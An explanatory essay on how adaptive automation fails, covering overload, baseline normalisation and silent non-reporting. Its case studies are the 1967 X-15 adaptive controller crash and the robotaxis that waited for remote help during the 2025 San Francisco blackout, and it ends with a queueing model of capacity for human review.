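# How adaptive automation fails in safety-critical work

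## Adaptive automation and three ways it can fail

Adaptive automation changes while it runs. It may change its settings, the model it has learned from data, or how much of a task it does in place of a person. Engineers use it in aircraft, power stations, cars and software because conditions vary, and a machine with fixed behaviour suits only the conditions its designers had in mind. Adaptation also makes failures harder to reconstruct, because the machine that an investigator examines after an accident may no longer behave as it did when it entered service.

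In a much-cited 1997 definition, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described automation as a machine's performance of a function that a person used to perform. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, note that the Commission has dropped the reference to people from its own definition. Its guidelines count any device or system that does all or part of a task as automation, because modern plants contain functions that no designer expected a person to do. The wider definition suits adaptive systems better, since many of them make small corrections far faster than any person could.

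### Three senses of "adaptive"

In human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, automation is "adaptive" when work moves between the person and the machine during operation. With automatic emergency braking, for example, the driver does the braking unless the car's sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted, in which case the car brakes. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) gives the ordinary autopilot as an example of static automation. A pilot can switch it on or off, but its share of the work stays the same while it is on.

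Control engineers use "adaptive" in a different sense. A controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and issues a correction. Its parameters determine how strongly it reacts to a given error, and an adaptive controller retunes them while it runs. The computer in a modern petrol car does this with fuel. It reads an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, works out whether the engine is getting too much or too little fuel for the air it takes in, and adjusts the injectors. If the same correction recurs, perhaps because the injectors have aged, the computer stores it and starts from the stored value next time.

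A machine learning system adapts through its model, a mathematical function whose many numerical settings come from training on data. Training can continue after release, as when a phone keyboard starts to suggest a surname that its owner has typed a few times. A model's behavior can also change with the context while its settings stay fixed. A chatbot asked to answer in French will usually keep doing so for the rest of the conversation, because the earlier text is part of the input to each later answer. Some people would not call this second kind adaptation, but the result is much the same for the user, since the system behaves differently at the end of the session than it did at the start.

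A single vehicle could adapt in all three ways at once, but the distinction matters because investigators need different evidence for each when something goes wrong. If work shifted between a person and the automation, they need a log of who or what was in control at each moment. If a controller was retuned, they need the history of its parameters. If a model was updated, they need its old versions and the data used to update it, so a company that keeps only the latest version of its software has discarded some of the evidence.

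### How work moves between people and machines

Human factors researchers call the machine's share of a task the degree of automation. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, use a standard scheme with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out the action. The degree rises as the machine takes more responsibility within a stage or moves into later stages. In their simulated air traffic control task, the lower-degree software highlighted aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant judged whether any pair would come too close. The higher-degree software resolved the conflict itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet, and then made an entry in a log.

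The person supervising such a system needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what the system is doing, comprehending what that means and projecting what will happen next. The idea comes from a 1995 model by Mica Endsley, which Vogl and colleagues summarise in these three terms. For example, an air traffic controller perceives two aircraft at the same altitude, comprehends that their paths converge, and projects that they will pass closer than the permitted minimum, which was five nautical miles in the Griffiths simulation. A controller who perceives everything but doesn't project what will happen next will intervene late. With high degrees of automation, routine performance tends to improve, but situation awareness and the ability to take over by hand tend to get worse.

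Adaptive automation, in the human factors sense, is an attempt to avoid that trade-off. The machine does more when the person is busy and less when they are not, so that the person keeps some involvement in the task. O'Hara and Higgins define it as a real-time change in the degree of automation in response to a change in the situation. They also cite a broader scheme by Feigh and colleagues, in which the machine may change when tasks happen, how it interacts with people or what information it shows them.

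Adaptive automation needs a trigger to shift work between the person and the machine. The simplest trigger is a schedule, which shifts work at a fixed time or place. Another is a direct command from the operator. Designers can also use critical events, such as the start of an emergency procedure, or task load, such as the number of aircraft in a sector. A performance trigger fires when the person misses a task or falls below a set standard. A physiological trigger uses measurements such as heart rate, eye movements or electrical activity in the brain as signs of strain or fatigue.

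Each of these triggers has drawbacks. Griffiths and colleagues point out that performance triggers act only after the person's performance has slipped. Physiological triggers could act earlier, but they may not reliably indicate a person's mental state. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, adds that the same readings may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a sensor artefact. Even when the system correctly detects strain, the automation should not necessarily take over more of the work, since the pilot may be coping well and an intervention may only add something new to keep track of. Vogl therefore treats doing nothing as a legitimate response that designers should weigh against the others.

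It can even be unclear whether the system should add or remove automation. Vogl and colleagues describe systems that add automation when workload is too high and remove it when workload is too low, to keep the pilot engaged. If such a system mistook an exhausted pilot for a bored one, it would remove automation when it should add it.

Many authors distinguish *adaptable* automation, where the operator decides when the division of work changes, from *adaptive* automation, where the system decides. O'Hara and Higgins treat the operator's command as just another trigger for a change, but they do describe the drawbacks of each approach. Asking for help takes effort, and operators need help when they have little effort to spare, so they sometimes don't ask. A system that decides by itself spares them that effort, but the change may distract or disorient them, and people are poor at noticing that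 an automated system has switched modes. *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback* describes a compromise in which a cockpit system measures the workload of two pilots, displays any imbalance and recommends a new split, but leaves the decision to them.

### Overload, normalisation and silent non-reporting

Adaptive systems can fail in many ways, but three recur across very different machines. Each raises a question that an investigator can try to answer from records.

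**Overload** occurs when demand on a controller, a human or a shared queue exceeds what it can handle in the time available. For a person, *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* uses the word for mental workload so high that performance may degrade or errors become more likely. A controller's limit is often physical. For example, a rudder can turn only so far. The largest correction that a controller can physically apply is its control authority. Once the rudder reaches its stop, the controller is in saturation, and a larger command has no further effect, even if it was calculated correctly.

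Queues are easier to quantify. Suppose ten people answer requests from a fleet of machines and each request takes two minutes, so they can clear five requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, the backlog grows by three a minute, and after twenty minutes sixty requests are waiting. A new request then has twelve minutes of work ahead of it. If arrivals now drop to four a minute, the backlog shrinks by only one a minute and takes an hour to clear. The definition includes the time available because staffing that looks ample as a daily average can be far too low during a twenty-minute surge, and the resulting delay lasts longer than the surge.

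**Did the baseline move towards the fault?** Monitors compare new measurements with a baseline, their reference for normal behaviour. Many adaptive systems update the baseline because machines wear in and seasons change, and a fixed baseline would cause many false alarms. *Normalisation* occurs when the baseline follows an abnormal condition, so that the monitor eventually classifies the fault as normal. To establish this, an investigator needs the earlier baseline, the later one, and independent evidence that the condition was a fault. The investigator then checks whether the earlier baseline would have flagged a measurement that the later one did not. People can shift their baselines too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls one form of this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standards.

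**Silent non-reporting** occurs when information about a fault doesn't reach someone who could act on it, whether or not anything detected the fault. There may have been no sensor to detect it, or the system may have recorded it in a file that nobody reads or sent a message to someone with no authority to stop the process. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) lists what an aircraft's automation should convey to its crew, including its current targets, its limitations in reaching them, whether it is approaching an operational boundary, and whether its data are valid. The list is useful for finding silent non-reporting because a system may convey some of these things and omit others. For example, it may display its target clearly without indicating that it will soon be unable to reach it. An alarm that the right person notices but ignores is not silent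 non-reporting, because the information reached them.

These three categories are a working grouping, not an established taxonomy. The safety researchers David Woods and Matthieu Branlat, for instance, divide the failures of adaptive systems differently. The three can also overlap. In the petrol engine described earlier, a cracked hose can let in air that the air-flow sensor does not measure, so the mixture contains too little fuel. The computer adds more and, if the shortfall persists, stores the correction as its new starting point. As the crack grows, so does the stored correction, and the car may drive much as before. This is normalisation and, for the driver, also silence, although a mechanic with the right tool could read the stored value at any time. Eventually the correction reaches its limit and the computer can compensate no further. The designers foresaw this problem and included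 a warning lamp that comes on when the correction grows too large. Without the lamp, the first sign of a long-standing fault might be an engine that runs badly for no apparent reason.

Some of these failures can happen without adaptation. A fixed alarm can stay silent, and a queue can overflow while every machine that feeds it works as it did when new. Adaptive automation also compensates for problems, which can hide a growing problem for as long as the compensation lasts.

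### What counts as an automation failure

The engine computer measured and calculated correctly and did what its designers intended, but a hose was broken. Human factors researchers disagree about whether the automation failed in cases like this. They have argued about it since 2023, when Skraaning and Jamieson published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, and several colleagues wrote replies.

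Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes a proposal that rejects both a narrow definition of automation failure, which counts only failures of the automated support system itself, and a broad one, which includes any human misconception about automation. The proposal places three categories between them. Elementary failures are isolated faults in a component. Systemic failures arise from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions, and include cases where automation works as designed but uses inaccurate data from another part that has failed. The third category covers breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation. Slips by people and organisations are separate from all three.

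van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, think that this scheme sorts failures by their visible symptoms, and they offer a complementary one based on mechanisms. Two of their four classes matter most here. In a basic failure something breaks, wears out or suffers from bad maintenance. Sensors and actuators (the motors and other devices that carry out commands) are the usual culprits, while faults in the calculation itself are rare. In a design-induced failure the hardware does what its designers programmed it to do, but in a context they did not foresee.

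Their main illustration is MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushes the nose down when the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wing meets the air too steeply and loses lift. MCAS is a plain if-then rule and is not adaptive in any of the three senses. It originally acted when the measured angle between wing and airflow was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. A faulty sensor could satisfy the first condition on an aircraft that was flying normally, and the rule would then run as written. A person who saw a continuous stall indication during a normal climb would suspect the sensor, but the rule did not check for this. The revised version, as van Paassen and colleagues describe it, also requires that the two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and that the function has not already acted during the same event. A component fault and a design-induced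 failure can therefore occur in the same chain of events, and repairing only the sensor would leave the design flaw in place.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that the field needs a classification to make progress. A failure is a drastic departure from an expected standard, and someone has to set that standard and decide where the system ends. Labels also influence who or what gets blamed. Adjudicators are led to inspect the technology by the label "automation failure" and the operator's training by "human performance challenges", and neither label helps much in holding a company or a regulator to account. Cooke similarly objects to the decision to treat human and organisational slips separately, since the design of the automation, or training that does not match it, may cause them.

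These objections are good reasons not to treat overload, normalisation and silent non-reporting as mutually exclusive. Chiou suggests that a taxonomy would be more useful with overlapping labels, because the people responsible for different parts of a system would then have to meet. The three questions above allow for such overlap, and an investigator can answer all of them without first deciding whether the automation "failed". However, the answers do not settle who is responsible. If ten people face eight requests a minute, demand exceeds capacity however the records are interpreted, but the fault could lie with the machines for sending so many requests or with the company for hiring only ten people.

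## The 1967 X-15 crash and its adaptive flight controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. On a typical flight, a B-52 bomber carried it to about 45,000 feet and released it, the pilot lit the rocket, and about twelve minutes later he landed it as a glider. On 15 November 1967 the third of the three X-15s, the only one with an adaptive controller, broke up during its descent, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues re-examined the accident for NASA in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), and knew of no other accident that had killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive controller.

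The X-15's tail surfaces steered it by deflecting air, so their effect depended on dynamic pressure, which rises with air density and the square of the speed. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot over the flights. A tail movement that had hardly any effect near the top of a flight could turn the aircraft sharply lower down. At high altitude, the pilot relied instead on small rockets called reaction controls.

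A controller's *gain* is the size of its correction for a given error. For pitch, the up-and-down rotation of the nose, the X-15's engineers expressed gain as degrees of tail deflection per degree per second of rotation. With a gain of 0.5, the controller moves the tail 2 degrees to correct an unwanted rotation of 4 degrees per second. Disturbances die away slowly if the gain is too low, but if it is too high, the controller overcorrects in one direction and then the other, and the aircraft oscillates. The gain at which this oscillation starts is called the critical gain. The tail is more effective in thick air, which lowers the critical gain, so a gain that suits thin air may be dangerous in thick air.

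With an adaptive controller, the designers didn't have to measure the airflow to look up a suitable gain in a table, or know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately. The other two X-15s flew without one, using gains that the pilot selected, and pilots rated their handling about as highly in most phases of flight. The adaptive aircraft was better in thin air and early in re-entry, when its high gain damped oscillations before the air thickened.

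### How the MH-96 set its gain

Honeywell's controller, the MH-96, first flew on the X-15 in December 1961. In pitch and roll it worked as follows:

1. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. An electronic model turned the command into the smooth response that the designers wanted, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. The controller subtracted the measured rate from the model's rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and sent the result to a servo, which drove the tail's hydraulic actuators.
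3. A filter picked out any oscillation at the frequency where this loop of servo and actuator would first become unstable.
4. A circuit compared the size of the oscillation with a fixed reference. If the oscillation was smaller, the gain went up; if it was larger, the gain went down.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) gives the comparison as y = |G_f(s)δ_ad| − k_set, where δ_ad is the controller's output, G_f(s) is the filter and k_set is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable oscillation. The gain rose when y was negative and fell when y was positive, so the controller searched for the critical gain and stayed close to it. As the tail lost effectiveness, the gain rose to compensate, and the aircraft's response to the stick stayed nearly the same.

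The method assumes that an oscillation at the filter's frequency comes from excessive gain. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), list other sources: turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements. Any of these could push the gain below its critical value. The reduced gain rarely mattered in the atmosphere, where even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling.

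The gain could also be too high. On re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkage delayed the oscillation that would have revealed this, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened. NASA engineers found that on two flights before the accident report was published, large commands had saturated the system and briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

The engineers also used the gain to arm and disarm the reaction control rockets. In very thin air the tail can hardly cause an oscillation, so the gain climbs to its maximum. A high gain therefore indicated that the aircraft needed its rockets. The controller armed them when the average gain reached 90 per cent and, to save fuel, disarmed them when it fell to 60 per cent. During development, sharp stick movements had lowered the gain enough to disengage the rockets for a moment. The engineers added a filter and changed the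 switching logic to tolerate brief dips, but electrical noise could lower the gain for much longer.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

The flight plan called for a climb to 250,000 feet and a full schedule of experiments. One used a moving probe in a wingtip pod, which had never operated on a high-altitude flight. The timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) puts the launch at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The disturbance lasted until 10:33:53, through the rest of the climb and the first part of the descent.

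At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. Six seconds later he switched his main attitude display to a mode pilots used only occasionally, for precise tracking. He then rocked the wings for an experiment but banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The controller's pitch and roll servos also disengaged at one point. Adams reported this and had them working again within about five seconds.

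Meanwhile, the noise had lowered the gain and disarmed the automatic reaction controls. They stayed off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, with no indication in the cockpit. According to Thompson and Welsh, the problem was harder to notice because, by coincidence, the controls had just rearmed each time Adams was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded as he expected.

The X-15 reached its peak altitude at about 10:32:51. The ground controller radioed a height of about 261,000 feet, while NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* gives 266,000 feet and a speed of Mach 5.2. At 10:33:05 Adams took hold of the left-hand stick, which controlled the rockets directly. He apparently knew by then that he had a control problem, but he seems to have misread the display, and his inputs increased the heading error. By the time the aircraft had descended through 240,000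 feet, it was turned 90 degrees to its flight path.

The aircraft then began to spin. Adams described it as "squirrelly" at 10:33:39 and reported the spin at 10:34:01. About ten seconds into the spin, the rotation exceeded 20 degrees per second, and a circuit intended to detect a failed gyroscope disconnected the yaw-rate signal, although the gyroscope was working. Again, the pilot had no indication of this. After three turns, at around 120,000 feet, some combination of control inputs and the aircraft's natural stability stopped the spin. The aircraft came out upside down in a 45-degree dive at Mach 4.7.

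Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the tail began to oscillate. It swung through a 20-degree range at 26 degrees per second, the fastest the actuators could move it, and the aircraft pitched violently with it. At 10:34:54, at roughly 60,000 feet, the forces became too great for the structure and the X-15 broke apart.

### Why the gain stayed too high

An actuator can saturate in position, when it reaches the end of its travel, or in speed, when it can't move any faster. At either limit, a higher gain adds no control.

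The MH-96 servo could move the tail up to 15 degrees either way from its trimmed position. Suppose the aircraft is rotating 10 degrees per second faster than commanded. At a gain of 0.4, the controller moves the tail 4 degrees, and at 0.8 it moves it 8. Now suppose the error is 50 degrees per second, as it might be in a spin. The controller commands 20 degrees at the lower gain and 40 at the higher, but the servo supplies only 15 in both cases, so doubling the gain has no immediate effect. Once the error falls back to 10 degrees per second, however, the tail will move twice as far as it would have with the original gain.

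Clipping also removes the oscillation that the adjustment rule uses to set the gain. If a command swings between 19 and 21 degrees and the limit is 15, the output stays at 15. A filter on that output detects no oscillation, so the gain rises. Something similar happened in the MH-96's electronics, where large, slow signals reached the electrical limits and masked the small, fast oscillation. During the spin, Adams's large commands and the aircraft's rapid rotation drove all the gains to their maximum in this way. The aircraft needed a much lower gain in the denser air below, but the pitch gain did not come down. Thompson and Welsh leave open whether the pilot's commands or the system's own kept it high.

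The tail's speed limit then sustained the oscillation. At 26 degrees per second, a sweep of 20 degrees takes about 0.8 seconds. If the controller commands a reversal sooner, the tail is still moving in the old direction when it should already have reversed. A correction this late can add to the oscillation instead of damping it. Raising the gain makes the commands larger but the tail no faster, so a lower gain would have given the tail a chance of keeping up.

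Another weakness of the X-15 was that the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. Once pitch commands had used all the surfaces' available movement, the system could not control or damp the roll. Thompson and Welsh think that faster actuators or separate surfaces would have prevented this failure. In their view, the system worked as designed, but the design did not allow for this combination of conditions. In van Paassen and colleagues' terms, a basic failure in the probe led to a design-induced failure in the controller.

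### The controller, the display and the pilot

The MH-96 controller contributed to the spin by disarming the reaction controls, which would otherwise have resisted the heading change, but it did not command the turn. It was more directly responsible for the breakup. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to structural loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 induced, and they note that the controller was known to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum.

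The display contributed to the crash mainly through its two modes. Adams had selected the precision mode, but his inputs with the left-hand stick were consistent with the normal mode. If he read the display as though it were in the normal mode, a movement that looked like a correction would have made the error worse. Once the computer had malfunctioned, he had no reliable backup for flight data at high altitude. Adams, who was flying alone, also got no indication about the rockets or the yaw gyroscope when the controller's capabilities changed.

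Adams made errors under an extremely high workload. He turned the wrong way, and he apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took over the rockets by hand. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. Adams also did not reduce the gain manually during the dive, although violent motion and high acceleration would have made this difficult even if he had known the cause.

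The accident board also suspected vertigo and, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, recommended screening future X-15 pilots for susceptibility to it. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments. Their finding weakens the board's explanation for how the drift began, but it doesn't cover the later minutes, when he turned the aircraft sideways.

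People on the ground had some of the information that Adams lacked. The data radioed from the aircraft had become erratic a minute after launch, and one controller noticed that its altitude and speed disagreed with the radar. Another saw unusually large servo movements and told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. The flight controller kept reassuring Adams about his heading, and at 10:33:25 said he was in "real good shape". Radar tracked the aircraft's path but could not show its heading, because above the atmosphere an aircraft can turn sideways without leaving its path. The board recommended adding a heading indicator to the control room. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. They also fault managers for not requiring environmental tests of experimental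 equipment, because such tests might have exposed the arcing probe.

The X-15's controller also automatically offset uneven thrust and changes in balance, which hid them from the pilot. The autopilot of China Airlines Flight 006 did the same for a time after an engine lost power in 1985. Thompson and Welsh report that the X-15 felt "completely solid" up to the loss of control. They attribute this to the stick commanding a rate of rotation. A fixed-gain controller could also work this way, so the solid feel did not come from adaptation as such.

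### Simulating the accident with a later controller

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined how the MH-96 and the aircraft might have interacted to cause the crash, and whether a newer adaptive controller could have prevented it. Their 2008 conference paper details an earlier version of their simulation, which combined a six-degree-of-freedom model of the aircraft's motion with a reconstruction of the MH-96. An automatic outer control loop replaced the pilot and followed a typical high-altitude flight path.

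The simulation represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted off course, stayed around 15 degrees off, left its planned path near the peak and entered a rapidly rolling dive. The adaptive gain also went into a self-sustaining oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce two events from the actual flight, the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre and the recovery from the spin.

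They then replaced the MH-96's inner loop with a controller that combined an adaptive part with fixed gains chosen for ten points along the flight path. With the same loss of effectiveness, the new controller completed the flight about as well as it did with no failure, even though the controls spent long periods at or near their limits. The right-hand surface now had only as much effect as one that could move 6 degrees either way, instead of 30.

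The new controller excludes errors caused by actuator saturation from its adaptation, because more gain cannot fix them. It first measures the error *e* between the aircraft's behaviour and that of a reference model. Since the designers know the actuator's limits, the controller can calculate e_Δ, the part of the error caused by saturation, and adapt only to the remainder, e − e_Δ. In the earlier example, where the controller commands 20 degrees and the actuator delivers 15, the controller would calculate the effect of the missing 5 degrees and leave it out of the adjustment.

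One simulated failure cannot support the conclusion by Dydek and colleagues that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with their controller. The simulation assumed an 80 per cent loss of tail effectiveness, whereas the NASA engineers traced the trouble to noise that lowered the gains and disarmed the rockets. The conference version does not list those rockets among its control inputs, and the simulation used an automatic loop, which cannot misread a display as a pilot can. The simulation shows that a sudden loss of tail effectiveness could produce a similar sequence, but not that it did so in 1967. It also relied on the radio transcript for the order of events, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the gain and servo position from the flight.

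The 2010 design accommodates limits on how far a control surface can move (magnitude saturation), but when the X-15 broke up, its tail was moving as fast as its actuators allowed (rate saturation). Later research, such as *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* by Gaudio and colleagues (2021), addresses both limits together.

Engineers can also give adaptation a smaller role. For NASA's Space Launch System rocket, VanZwieten (2017) describes a conventional controller with scheduled gains and an adaptive part that modifies its response. In test cases, the adaptive part made the system markedly more robust without worsening its performance in the conditions the designers had planned for. The MH-96 also had parallel fixed-gain channels, but they only set a minimum gain and could not lower the gain when it was too high.

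## Robotaxis waiting for human help in the San Francisco blackout of 2025

The X-15's controller reached physical limits on how far and how fast the tail could move, whereas a driverless taxi fleet is limited by the number of people available to answer its requests for help. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city, and the taxis sent more requests than staff could answer promptly. Some of the taxis waited in the road.

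Waymo's service is adaptive in the human factors sense, because part of a driving decision can move from the vehicle to a person during a trip. The vehicle's uncertainty triggers this shift, so the number of staff Waymo needs depends on how many vehicles are uncertain at once.

### Remote assistance at a dark signal

Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in order of arrival. Applying this rule takes some judgement, because a signal may be working but hidden behind a lorry, or a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that in some cases the vehicle asks remote assistance to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, then waits for the answer.

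Remote assistance staff answer questions from the vehicle but do not drive it. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). These figures date from February 2026, and Waymo has not published its staffing for the day of the blackout. About one agent for every 43 vehicles can be enough if most vehicles need no help most of the time.

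Waiting is a reasonable choice for a single vehicle. Entering a junction when it shouldn't may cause a collision, whereas asking an agent for help causes only a short delay if the agent answers in a few seconds. But the delay depends on how busy the agents are, which the vehicle can't control. In CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) of a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer Jack Stoddard explained that early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, the company had biased the vehicles towards asking for confirmation "out of an abundance of caution".

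### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area for at least some of the time between noon and 11 pm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) contains the city's evidence and also covers the fire, police and emergency management departments.

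| Time | Waymo | SFMTA |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are already dark, but vehicles cross them without notable problems | |
| 2:20 pm | | Firefighters reach the substation where the outage began, find a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 pm | Some vehicles start returning to the depot because Waymo's own facilities have lost power | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
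| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume and answers slow down | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo vehicle on the way; staff call the hotline at 5:28 |
| 5:43 pm | | Dispatchers report a Waymo vehicle fully blocking a street near a fire; one is still on hold at 5:53 |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall vehicles | Staff call again to ask when a Waymo field team will reach the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
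| 6:00–8:00 pm | | Reports of incidents involving automated vehicles reach their peak |

Waymo does not explain why the requests surged at about five o'clock, although signals had been dark since noon. Nightfall may have been a cause, since the sun set shortly before five that day and an unlit junction is harder to interpret in the dark, but this is a guess. Traffic may also have worsened as the outage went on. The service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

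Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" among the 829 vehicles in the affected area, an average of about two per vehicle. The commission defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and staff or first responders retrieved the rest by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals in its account of a city hearing on 2 March. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently confusing stops with vehicles.

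The 1,593 stops are an imperfect measure of how often vehicles waited for an agent. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as congestion or the erratic behaviour of other drivers, and that some of the retrieved vehicles had parked out of the way. But the count leaves out waits of less than two minutes. It also treats a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or how quickly its agents responded.

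Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post about the outage, reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This count shows that the vehicles could usually handle a dark signal, but not how long they took or how many crossings needed an agent's approval. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because many of the stops were not at dark signals.

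According to the city, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's responder hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold, while the other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes. The vehicles' requests for remote assistance may have had a different delay, but at the March hearing, Waymo's representatives blamed the surge in those requests for slow answers on the hotline as well.

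A blocked ambulance crew therefore had trouble reaching the people who could have the obstruction removed. The same surge that had helped cause the obstruction also delayed the crew's report, so for a time those people didn't know about it.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo vehicle blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. First responders recorded that they had moved vehicles themselves in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. The city thinks its count is far too low because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork. It also acknowledges that its records cannot cleanly separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage. The emergency line took about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and the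 large majority were unrelated to automated vehicles.

### How the queue grows

Even a modest surge can cause long waits. In a made-up example, 30 agents each answer two requests a minute, or 60 in total. If 70 arrive each minute, demand exceeds capacity by only a sixth, but after half an hour 300 vehicles are waiting, and a new request must wait five minutes for an agent.

This example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a vehicle waiting for an answer does not usually send new ones. Suppose instead that each moving vehicle sends a request every ten minutes. Then 600 moving vehicles produce 60 requests a minute, exactly as many as the agents can answer. At any moment, about 100 vehicles would be stationary in a fleet of 700, and about 300 in a fleet of 900. The wait would settle at a little under two minutes in the smaller fleet and five minutes in the larger. Once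 the fleet exceeds 600 vehicles, each additional vehicle adds one to the queue on average. This version still leaves out the traffic stuck behind the stationary vehicles.

In normal conditions, the same 30 agents could seem more than sufficient. Suppose the fleet usually sends 40 requests a minute, each for a separate reason, such as a double-parked van or a confusing lane closure. Because the requests are independent, their fluctuations partly average out. The number arriving in a given minute would typically vary by about six (the square root of 40), and it would exceed 60 in only about one minute in 800. The agents would clear the small excess almost at once.

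The number of help requests varies proportionally less in a larger fleet. At 400 requests a minute, the typical variation is 20, or 5 per cent of the mean, compared with 16 per cent at 40 requests a minute. A company that plans for independent requests will therefore conclude that it needs proportionally fewer spare agents as it grows. A power cut removes this advantage because it gives many vehicles the same reason to request help at once. If each vehicle becomes 75 per cent more likely to send a request, the total rises by 75 per cent, however large the fleet is, and the company has too few spare agents to handle the increase. Alarm floods in control rooms have a similar cause, when a single fault sets off many alarms.

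The outage also affected the people who might have helped clear the queue. On an ordinary Saturday, they could have dealt with a few stranded vehicles. During the blackout, city dispatchers were busier than usual, firefighters were answering extra emergency calls, and Waymo's facilities had lost power.

### A capacity limit for human review

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) analyses a more general version of the problem, in which software handles easy tasks and refers difficult ones to human experts. Its main examples are fraud detection, content moderation and radiology, but a vehicle's request for confirmation has a similar structure.

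Tasks arrive at an average rate λ, and the software gives each a risk score S between 0 and 1. It refers a task to a person if the score reaches a threshold. The organisation decides how much expected harm from automated errors it will tolerate, which determines the highest acceptable threshold, T̄(θ). Here θ is the current state of the software's reliability. When reliability gets worse, the same score means a greater risk, so the threshold has to come down and more tasks go to people. The minimum rate at which people must receive tasks in state θ is

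λ_min(θ) = λ · P(S ≥ T̄(θ)).

If the system spends a fraction π_θ of its time in each state, the average human capacity it requires is

Λ_req = Σ π_θ λ_min(θ).

If *m* experts each complete μ tasks per unit of time, their total capacity is mμ. Wang and Rachev prove that if Λ_req is less than mμ, some policy meets the safety limit and keeps the expected queue finite. If Λ_req is greater than mμ, every policy either breaks the safety limit or lets the queue grow without bound. Better software for choosing which tasks to refer cannot prevent this, so the organisation has to hire more people or accept fewer tasks.

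The proof assumes that tasks arrive independently (as a Poisson process), that their risk scores are independent draws from a single distribution, and that the time an expert needs follows an exponential distribution. It also assumes that the experts are interchangeable, that the queue can hold any number of tasks, and that reliability changes at random among a fixed set of states.

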